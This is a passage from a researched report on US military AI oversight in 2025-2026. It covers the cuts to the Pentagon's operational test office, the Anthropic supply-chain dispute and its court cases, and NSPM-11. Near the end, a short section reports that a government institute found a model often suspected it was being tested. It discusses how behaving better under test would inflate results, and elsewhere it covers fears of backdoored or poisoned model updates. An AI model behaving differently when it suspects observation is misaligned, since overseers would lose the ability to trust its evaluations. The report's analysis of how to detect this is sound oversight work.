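| School strike in Iran, 2026 | None known for the targeting software | No one known |

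Three of the nine cases had a documented consequence of this kind, and the evidence for the boats depends on anonymous sources. In all three, the people who acted were building or buying the system. A developer who fixes a fault at once is doing a good job, but the public record shows no case of an independent reviewer stopping or changing an AI system because of a test result. DOT&E came closest when it rejected test plans for programs it did not name.

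The nine cases are not a representative sample, and secrecy distorts them further. Classification can hide failures, but it can also hide cases in which a tester found a fault and had it fixed, so the count of three is a minimum. Classification probably hides the most sensitive weapons most often, including any that went through senior review. Companies and the military services have reasons to publicize successes, while failures tend to become public when someone leaks a video or a test summary.

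Physical accidents are also easier to discover than recognition mistakes. A drone that falls 8,000 feet leaves wreckage and witnesses, while a model's wrong label may leave only an entry in a classified log, and a missed object may leave no record. This may be why no one has publicly traced any of the crashes or accidents in the table to a learned model, even though Maven's own figures show that such models make many mistakes.

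## 2025 to 2026: a smaller test office and a relocated AI office

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and stop using contractors. Less than six months earlier, the office had issued the department's first test manual for AI systems. In August, the department moved its AI office, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, into the organization that develops new technology. Both offices kept their formal powers, but the test office lost many of the staff who exercised them.

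### What Hegseth ordered

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo from Hegseth, cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the test office. Hegseth told the office to drop any work the law does not require. It could keep 30 civilians, including no more than one from the Senior Executive Service (the government's senior managers), and 15 military staff. The other civilians would get layoff notices within seven days, and the senior executives went on leave immediately.

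Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge. Quade was still performing the director's duties when DOT&E published its annual report in March 2026, so the office went at least nine months without a Senate-confirmed director.

Contracting officers also had seven days to end all of the test office's contractor support. To get any of it back, the office had to wait 60 days and then submit a request for the Deputy Secretary to review. This gave an official outside the office a say in how much technical help the office could use to check the department's weapons.

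Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office cost roughly $377 million a year to run, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, so this would be a cut of almost 80%. Even if each civilian cost $250,000 a year, removing 100 of them would save only $25 million, so most of the saving had to come from other spending. Much of the office's money went to outside experts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* lists contracts with two nonprofit research organizations, the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, the company CACI, and several universities, and puts the number of contract staff at between 100 and 200.

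The Institute for Defense Analyses supplied much of the test office's analysis. In June 2025 its president, Norton Schwartz, told employees that the Pentagon had ended all of the institute's tasks for the office and that the institute could not keep its existing staff without the money. The institute also managed the department's raw test data, and GAO found that the halt disrupted the test office's access to the data for about two months. During that time, the office's action officers, who follow individual weapon programs, were also trying to cover for colleagues who had left.

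Greg Zacharias, the test office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the experts worked out how to choose a set of test flights within budget and checked whether the data supported a test's conclusions. AI programs need a lot of this help because each program decides under the AI test manual how many trials are enough. William LaPlante, the under secretary for acquisition in the Biden administration, expected the need for such experts to grow as weapons used more AI and complex software.

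### How many people the office lost

Published counts of the office's civilian staff before the cuts range from 82 to 126, partly because some sources count authorized posts, filled or vacant, and others count the people working there. GAO lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that 82 civilians and 12 military members worked there. If the two civilian figures cover the same jobs, seven posts were vacant.

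Vacancies do not explain the other counts. CBS News reported 118 civilian employees. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), an article on GAO's findings, gives 126 positions, 106 of them filled. Some counts may include civilians whom the military services employed at the office, a group that Hegseth's memo treats separately, but that is a guess. The apparent size of the cut to 30 depends on the starting count, and is 66% from 89 or 75% from 118.

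GAO's figures by unit are the most useful, because they show where the office lost posts and where it regained them.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
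| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total authorized civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of civilian posts was back to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The 45 posts in Hegseth's memo are a different count, made up of 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The cyber unit regained almost all the posts it had lost, while the land unit regained only one of 15.

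The office also lost seniority when action officers from the top grade of the ordinary civil service took over its deputy directors' duties while keeping their own programs. The deputies had been senior executives, with a standing roughly equal to a two-star general's when they dealt with the services. The change could weaken the office even where its legal powers are the same, since a general may find it easier to put off a request for test data from someone of lower rank. The director told GAO that he was trying to turn the deputy jobs into senior supervisory posts.

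### Fewer programs to watch

The test office's oversight list had between 237 and 266 programs in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. It fell from 265 programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025, a drop of 35%. Some programs left because they had finished testing or the department had canceled them or merged them with others. The office decided that it no longer needed to oversee some of the rest. The drop therefore overstates the loss of oversight, although in earlier years new programs had roughly replaced the ones that left.

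The watchdog group POGO counted only programs that the office had marked for operational testing, and found a drop from 251 to 152. The main example in POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* is the XM7, the Army's new rifle. The office dropped operational testing of the rifle but kept live-fire testing, although it had found in its latest annual report at the time that an XM7 with its electronic sight was unlikely to get through a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

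Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff had more to do. The office had about three programs for every authorized civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026, and the workload per person grew by more than those figures show because the office also lost contractors. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The reorganization also reduced the office's secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but concluded that they limited the "depth and breadth" of oversight.

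Much of this evidence comes from interviews with people who took on the extra work and would benefit from more staff. GAO identified a higher risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it found no confirmed case. But it finished the audit only 13 months after the memo, and a fault that testers miss may not show up until a weapon has been in service for years.

### Whether AI oversight was among the losses

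POGO names no AI program among those that left the list, and GAO's staffing table has no separate unit for AI or autonomy. An autonomous drone would presumably go to the unit that covers its type of warfare. The cuts in the air and land units could therefore affect oversight of uncrewed combat aircraft and the Army's loitering munitions, even if nobody was targeting AI.

DOT&E eliminated its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times, and this is the clearest loss from the cuts. Before the cuts, DOT&E had been developing new test methods under a science and technology plan released in January 2021. It later built this work into a five-part strategy, and one part was meant to help testers adapt to new technologies. Judging by its name, the directorate did much of this work, and probably some of the work on the AI manual. The manual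 still has no procedures for generative AI or reinforcement learning, and the office may have lost the people best placed to write them.

Hegseth's instruction to drop non-statutory work also puts AI testing at a disadvantage. The main testing statutes do not mention AI, so a manager could treat new AI test methods as optional while keeping the reports on ships and aircraft that Congress requires by name. The office still has to approve test plans for major programs that contain AI, but the law does not require it to keep staff who understand machine learning models.

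Action officers also reported a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare. This matters for autonomous weapons because enemy jamming is one of the main reasons to let a weapon choose targets without its operator. A test with weak or unrealistic jamming might never cause the weapon to choose targets on its own.

The test office already had limited oversight of programs on the middle tier, a faster pathway for prototyping and rapid fielding. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. Action officers feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire testing. An AI program that is not on the list must still follow the AI manual, but it does not need the test office to approve its test strategy.

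### The case for the cuts

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told reporters that the decision would remove redundancy and give the services "greater trust", according to DefenseScoop. The services' own test agencies, which run most operational tests, would remain. The argument has some merit, since the test office reviews work that other government testers have already planned and analyzed. Frank Kendall, a former acquisition under secretary and Air Force secretary, valued the office but called it "burdensome" and thought scaling back its expanded scope "might make some sense".

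A second review of the same test is redundant only if the first reviewer is free to report bad news. The service test agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, and LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's test center would always have the clout to get a fault fixed. He called the operational test office "the hammer" because it could report weak testing to Congress. The office could do a smaller review and still play that role, but Hegseth cut its staff before the department had published any analysis of how many people the work required.

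The services may also have fewer testers to rely on. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked how the department's plans accounted for the services reducing their own test capabilities (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They also cited the department's admission that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review. They wrote that the department had still not justified the reorganization by May 2026.

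Another account links the cuts to Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system for the United States. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the test office's plans to oversee Golden Dome's testing had at least partly triggered the cuts. Zacharias also suspected that the department wanted to field such programs quickly, and summed up the attitude as "No testers, no failures". Neither account proves what Hegseth intended, but both are consistent with his later speeches. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

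Hegseth wanted the department to accept more failed or wasteful programs so that troops would get useful equipment sooner. That could work for a prototype that engineers can discard. It is a poor argument for reducing operational testing, because the troops who use the weapon bear the risk when testers miss a fault.

### Does testing cause delay or reveal it late?

A team can lose time waiting for a test range or for someone to approve a test plan, or repairing a fault that a test found. Only the waiting is due to testing itself, since the fault would exist anyway. Hegseth's memo includes no figures for either kind of delay.

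The approval process takes time, but the test office's figures for fiscal 2025 showed that outright refusals are rare. Those figures leave out any weeks of negotiation before approval. The second kind of delay has clearer examples. The Air Force's KC-46 tanker needed a substantial redesign of the camera system its crew uses for refueling, because the original did not work as intended. The Army did not fully develop a test program for the Bradley fighting vehicle until the design was far along, and the vehicle then failed to meet requirements for weight, operation in water and the number of soldiers it could carry.

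GAO's December 2025 review of test policy also suggests that testing comes too late. GAO compared the department's policies with the practices of leading product developers, which test in short cycles and involve testers from the start. The policies for major weapons and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely left out early involvement of testers. GAO's 13 recommendations included involving testers in acquisition strategies, getting continuing input from users and making more use of digital twins (computer models of a system that engineers keep up to date with real data).

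GAO and Hegseth therefore agree that the old way of testing is too slow, and the test office is partly responsible for it. GAO directed at least one recommendation on revising the policies to both the test office and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. But GAO's remedy would bring testers into more programs early, which is hard to do now that there are fewer of them. It would also require the office to rewrite its policies after losing its policy directorate. The department had fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations but, according to Warren and Norcross, had not addressed any of the 13 by August 2026.

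Early involvement would be particularly useful for learned models. If a company plans to train a truck detector on desert footage, a tester who sees the data plan before the company signs a contract can ask for forest footage. If the tester only finds the gap in the final operational test, they can only recommend retraining, after which much of the testing has to start again. Two former directors of the test office made a similar point in War on the Rocks (2025). They wanted ways to anticipate problems earlier instead of huge trials followed by months of fixes, and warned against learning too late that "AI guidance fails under enemy jamming".

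On this evidence, testing causes some delay, but finding faults late seems to be the larger problem. A smaller test office could shorten the wait for approvals, but it would not prevent faults, and troops would probably discover more of them.

### The AI office moves down

In August 2025 the department put its AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), the Council on Foreign Relations called this a demotion and worried mainly that it would slow the spread of AI. Senior Pentagon officials said it would lead to an "AI-first" push. Neither position concerns whether the office could check AI systems more independently.

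Before the move, the AI office's chief could take a disagreement straight to the Deputy Secretary, who outranks every under secretary, although the office had never been an independent reviewer. After the move, the chief reported to an under secretary whose main job is to develop technology. If the two disagreed about whether a system was ready, the under secretary could settle the matter before it reached the Deputy Secretary.

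The move also affects the senior review of autonomous weapons. The AI office and the research under secretary's organization both sit on the working group that prepares cases, so the move left two of the group's members answering to the under secretary, who also votes on whether development may begin. They could still give different advice, but the AI office's representative would have to contradict the under secretary to do so.

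The research under secretary also oversees developmental testing, and testers there had been writing AI guidebooks while the AI office wrote its own test guides. Having both groups under one official could make it easier to combine their advice and get testers into projects early, as GAO recommended.

The move put another layer of management between the responsible AI staff and the Deputy Secretary, who had issued the 2022 strategy they were coordinating. Some of their work continued, and Johnson was still presenting the toolkit in September 2025, a month after the move. The move did not take away any power to block projects, because the staff had none before it.

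### How Congress responded

Members of both parties questioned the cuts to the test office. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said they "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy". Jack Reed, the committee's top Democrat, called them "reckless and damaging". Senators raised the cuts again in July 2025 at the confirmation hearing of Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead the office, according to Breaking Defense's *Senators question path ahead for culled Pentagon weapons testing office* (2025).

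In her written answers to the committee, Henninger described her earlier work in artificial intelligence and her time as the test office's senior adviser for software and cybersecurity. At the hearing, Warren asked her to commit to adding programs to the oversight list when Congress requested it, as the office had done before. POGO reports that Henninger declined. A week later, before the Senate had voted on her nomination, the office released its shorter list.

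In October, Warren and Norcross warned Hegseth that a weaker test office put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Congress responded that December with section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office, including support from federally funded research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. But Congress did not set a minimum staff size or reverse the memo. The Secretary still proposes the budget and can argue that a small one is sufficient.

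The Senate Armed Services Committee had used its report on the defense bill to request the GAO review. In the explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law, lawmakers also gave the test office 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. As of May 2026, the office had not submitted that report.

GAO made no formal recommendations in June 2026 but raised several matters for lawmakers to consider. It asked whether the law should explicitly require the test office to oversee middle-tier and classified programs, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing to do what Congress expects. It also asked whether the department needed its own store of test data, so that a canceled contract would not cut testers off again, and whether the office needed more secure workspace. A change to the law on middle-tier programs could matter most for AI, because oversight of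 faster projects would depend less on the director's choice and the staff available.

In their August 12 letter, Warren and Norcross urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and answer 26 questions within two weeks. They asked whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs left the oversight list. They also asked how the test office would measure its performance, including in duties where automation or AI might supplement its staff.

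The letter also dealt with the removal of the test office's annual reports from its public website. POGO found that the office had taken down links to 25 years of reports on July 30, and argued that this appeared to break a law requiring the department to post reports to Congress online. Terrill recounts that an official defended the decision by saying adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of the military's weaknesses. That concern has some basis, because combining many unclassified facts can reveal more than any one of them. But on August 17 the reports were still at their old web addresses, where a search engine could find them, and POGO had made its own copies. The office's publications page now links only to the current oversight list, which requires a government-issued access card to open, so most outsiders cannot use it to check whether a new AI system is listed.

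## 2025 to 2026: general-purpose AI models bought from companies

In July 2025, two months after Hegseth cut the operational test office, the department signed agreements with four leading AI companies for general-purpose models, the kind that run commercial chatbots. The AI test manual does not cover these models because it excludes generative AI. The department relied instead on security approvals, its own evaluations and the terms of its contracts. In February 2026 those terms led to a public break with one of the companies, Anthropic. In June President Trump made the department's position government policy and ordered standard test methods.

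### How the models came in

The department made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). They were "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal contracting rules. Such agreements help attract companies that rarely sell to the government, because both sides can negotiate more freely over intellectual property and accounting. GAO had found earlier that they also risk reducing accountability and transparency.

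Signing an agreement did not clear a model for use. The most detailed public account of how the department cleared one concerns Anthropic's model, Claude, and appears in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret projects. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration approved Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified data. These approvals covered the company and its computer systems, but not the accuracy of Claude's answers.

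Before it was used, each new version of Claude also went through security tests and an evaluation by the department and the cloud companies that host it. The evaluators gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its behavior with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise the evaluation, and the department could refuse to approve a version because of its results. Lin's account relies on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. It gives no pass mark and mentions no version that failed.

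In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. An official can refuse the site an authority to operate, mainly on security grounds, but it is much less clear who checked the quality of the chatbots' answers. Lin's findings cover Claude but not how the department tested the other companies' models. General-purpose models are also hard to test because people may use them for different jobs, and good results in summarizing a maintenance manual are weak evidence that a model can draft a contract.

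Hegseth put speed first in the AI strategy he issued on January 9, 2026. He wanted staff to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The operational test office is supposed to get 30 days' notice before a single test of a program on its oversight list. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board that could waive requirements not written into statute. Most duties specific to AI testing are in instructions and manuals, so the board could in principle waive nearly all of them. He ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not rule out uses the law allowed.

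Under all these arrangements, the people who could reject a model worked for the department that wanted it. It is not publicly known whether the operational test office has added any of these models to its oversight list.

### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, among other things. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to remove all its limits. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

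Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" and threatened to declare it a supply chain risk if it refused. That label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would mean treating Claude as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it.

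Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The campaign against Iran, in which the military used Claude for targeting, began a day later. In early March the department gave its organizations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

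### Whether a supplier's limits are a check

Anthropic defended its limits on Claude's use mainly as a judgment about what Claude could do reliably. Amodei told the department that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He thought Claude was not capable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A developer may well know about weaknesses that a customer's tests would miss, and engineers routinely respect a manufacturer's limits, such as the maximum load on a crane.

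The limit on surveillance rested only partly on claims that could be tested. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and testers could check for that. But he also believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. This is a judgment about law and politics, and test results do not give the company special authority on either subject.

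The department answered that the President and the military leaders under him decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If he was right, an officer could have been waiting on the phone during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department's position more broadly, arguing that a company is free to criticize the government or turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses.

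In practice Anthropic had very little control, because it could not see the department's prompts, change a model after delivery or shut it off. Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and they cannot block anything. The limits were contractual promises that only the department could keep, and Anthropic might never find out if it broke one. A supplier in that position is independent of the military, but its limits do not amount to oversight because it cannot see the evidence or stop a use.

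There is also no known case in which Anthropic stopped an operation. Michael cited a company executive who had questioned the use of Claude in one, but identified no step the company took to prevent it. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

Anthropic's limits could still have had some effect, because department lawyers would have had to address them before anyone put Claude in an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 already requires senior review of such a weapon unless it is exempt, so Anthropic's limit would have added little if that review worked. But if officials had waived the review or classified the weapon as exempt, the limit would have been one of the few remaining barriers, and the department could not have removed it by itself.

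### What the courts decided

The department's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the label. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and Lin found that the department had broken them by using Michael's instead. Michael had also led the negotiations, and he oversaw the AI office, which had made the agreement with Anthropic and had been part of his organization since August 2025.

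Michael called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could reach a model already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black box. It still worried that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update. But an update to Claude is an entirely new model, which the department evaluates before use. Lin pointed out that the government had not explained in its record why those tests would miss a hidden bias. She also cited an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation. In it he wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

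On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252 of Title 10, the procurement law on which the label was based. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

The department had also acted under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that action in a federal appeals court in Washington. The court ruled for the department on September 25 by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still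 unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

Their description also fits the models the department bought from Anthropic's competitors. If tests cannot rule out a hidden fault in an update, the department has to trust whichever company supplies it. The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, but it based this on the company's conduct in the negotiations and the press, not on a test result.

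On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company objected in its petition that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

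For now, the September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those its contractors run. Lin rejected the much broader ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, and other agencies' orders to stop using its products. Neither case required the judges to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for the uses Anthropic had prohibited.

### The June 2026 memorandum

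*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, directs the department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work to adopt AI faster and to make sure their systems have four properties.

| Property | Meaning in the memorandum | What testers still have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Which conditions to test, and for how long |
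| Robust | It keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended conditions | How far outside, and how much loss to accept |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue chosen objectives | How to measure internal behavior |
| Controllable | People can monitor it and take corrective action | How quickly they must be able to act |

"Robust" is the most useful addition for testers, because it restores an idea that Esper had dropped from the ethical principles. A tester who wants forest pictures for the truck finder could now cite a presidential policy that mentions conditions outside the intended ones. Like the earlier rules, the policy doesn't set a numerical standard for passing.

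Trump also told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could block, disable or degrade a system that users depend on. Companies may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This restriction on changes helps testing, because a supplier could otherwise replace a model that had passed with one that nobody had evaluated. Anthropic already had no technical means of replacing Claude Gov in this way.

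It is less clear how the ban applies to a model trained to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked on the problem. A contracting officer could see such refusals as a company preventing use, or as a normal feature of a product the agency chose.

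Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows. An agency head can make exceptions for up to a year, including for testing, and must report each exception to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* linked these exceptions to the National Security Agency (NSA), which was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told the publication that officials would still have to implement the policy contract by contract. The threat of termination could also lead to fewer useful warnings from suppliers, since one that finds a dangerous fault might hesitate to insist on limiting the model's use.

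### What the memorandum kept and dropped

The new memorandum replaced President Biden's, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

| Subject | 2024 memorandum | NSPM-11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of leading models | The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, leads voluntary tests before and after public release, while other agencies do classified ones | National security agencies write standard methods for their own use |
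| Rights | Protects human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety | Upholds Americans' constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy, and forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship and built-in ideological bias |
| Other countries | Develops international norms for AI | Shares findings about foreign AI threats with allies |

Supporters of the old policy disagree about how much changed. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era rules, sees more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. His assessment appears with one by Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the JAIC, told Breaking Defense that he saw no dramatic break and approved of the emphasis on testing, but warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation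 is a catastrophe waiting to happen." *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

The main loss for oversight is the role of a civilian tester outside the national security agencies, though that role was limited because companies took part voluntarily. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) mentions a separate executive order on advanced models that Trump issued on June 2. Some voluntary checks may continue under that order.

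Nguyen is mainly concerned with whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use, and he thinks Congress should set the limits. If the department alone interprets the law, only its own lawyers limit what it can do under "any lawful use", unless someone outside the department learns of a use and can challenge it.

### Deadlines and test methods

Trump set deadlines of 90 and 120 days, which fell on September 3 and October 3, 2026. The tasks most relevant to assurance were these:

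| Task | Due | Does the memorandum require publication? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | September 3 | No |
| Classified annex | September 3 | No |
| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | September 3 | No |
| Faster purchasing of the newest models from several suppliers | October 3 | No |
| Joint strategy for AI risk and assurance | October 3 | It provides for White House review before publication |
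| Standard test methods | October 3 | Only "where appropriate", after White House review |

It is unconfirmed whether officials met these deadlines, and they could have finished several of the tasks without any public sign. Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance immediately but allowed 90 days for a new governance policy, so a late policy would prolong the gap between the two.

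The test methods could eventually fill the gap that the AI test manual left on generative AI. Trump assigned the work to the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, who is to act through the head of the NSA. The memorandum does not mention the operational test office, which wrote the manual. The test range will take longer, because only the plan for it had a deadline and construction depends on funding from Congress.

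The department issued one binding rule during this period, though it may be unrelated to the memorandum. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's chief information officer signed an instruction on August 31 covering software written with AI. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. Organizations in the department must check the performance of AI tools before deploying them, monitor them in use and record the models, versions and main datasets. These records would help an outside reviewer trace a fault, but the organizations check the tools themselves.

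### What federal buyers learned

GAO's April 2026 study examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies. The four military acquisitions were Maven, an Air Force chatbot, an Army program to improve targeting from combat vehicles, and the Army's Project Linchpin, which supplies shared AI infrastructure and testing services. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract, though GAO did not choose the cases to represent all federal AI. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests did not yet exist because AI services vary so much.

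Maven is GAO's best example of the problems caused by leaving testing out of a program's early contracts. The department first paid for Maven without documented requirements because it wanted the software quickly. Officials at NGA, which runs the imagery side of the program, later found that they could not hold companies to their weekly deliveries. They have since been adding performance requirements to new contracts. They also give small contracts to several companies and test the products before making a larger commitment, so the agency can reject a poor model before spending much on it.

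Data rights were harder because Maven's staff had to decide before signing a contract how much of a company's data and intellectual property the government would need for a later competition. They held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff and still wanted more training. Officials on several established programs told GAO that owning the data mattered more than owning the algorithm. Owning the data also makes sense for testing, since a program with its own labeled data can evaluate a replacement model without the first supplier's help.

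The civilian cases show why testing has to continue after purchase. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used a model to find damaged buildings in aerial images, and its staff expected errors in regions unlike those in the training data. They did not document what they had learned, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known. The General Services Administration runs the same tests on leading chatbot models over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify their higher prices.

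Buyers can also reject AI systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a system for detecting suicide risk in survey responses before it entered production, after officials decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. In GAO's military example, the Army turned down a proposal to license AI for its new combat vehicles solely because of the price, which was about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

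GAO recommended that the department require officials to collect and share lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and the department agreed. Its policies in September 2025 did not require this, so the next program to buy a model could easily have repeated Maven's early mistakes.

### When a model suspects a test

Even careful, repeated tests of general-purpose models may predict less about their behavior in the field than they seem to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that one model often suspected it was being tested. This does not prove that the model acts differently in tests, but if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in the field, and more trials of the same kind will not correct the error. Evaluators could check for this by comparing a model's answers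 in tests with its answers to similar requests in real work. The department would have to make that comparison for Claude Gov, because Anthropic cannot see the prompts.

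## 2026: the order to revise autonomous weapons policy again

In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered standard test methods for AI, President Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline was September 3, but no new version was public by early December, so the 2023 version, which requires senior review of some autonomous weapons, still seems to apply. During the same months, Hegseth set up new organizations to buy and use drones in large numbers, and committees in Congress drafted their own rules.

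### No new text by December

In one sentence, the White House told the department to review the directive every year and to update it so that the military adopts AI deliberately and chooses systems that "respect the chain of command". The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for rigorous testing and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Trump did not mention the directive's requirement for human judgment, its senior review or its waivers. Hegseth could keep, shorten or abolish the senior review and still claim to have followed the order.

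*Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, treated the update as still to come. Almost three weeks after the deadline, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still discussed revising the directive as a proposal and described the two-stage senior review as current. The department could have issued a new version without announcing it, since the notice it must send to Congress does not have to be public. That would depart from 2023, when it announced the rewrite on the day Hicks signed it.

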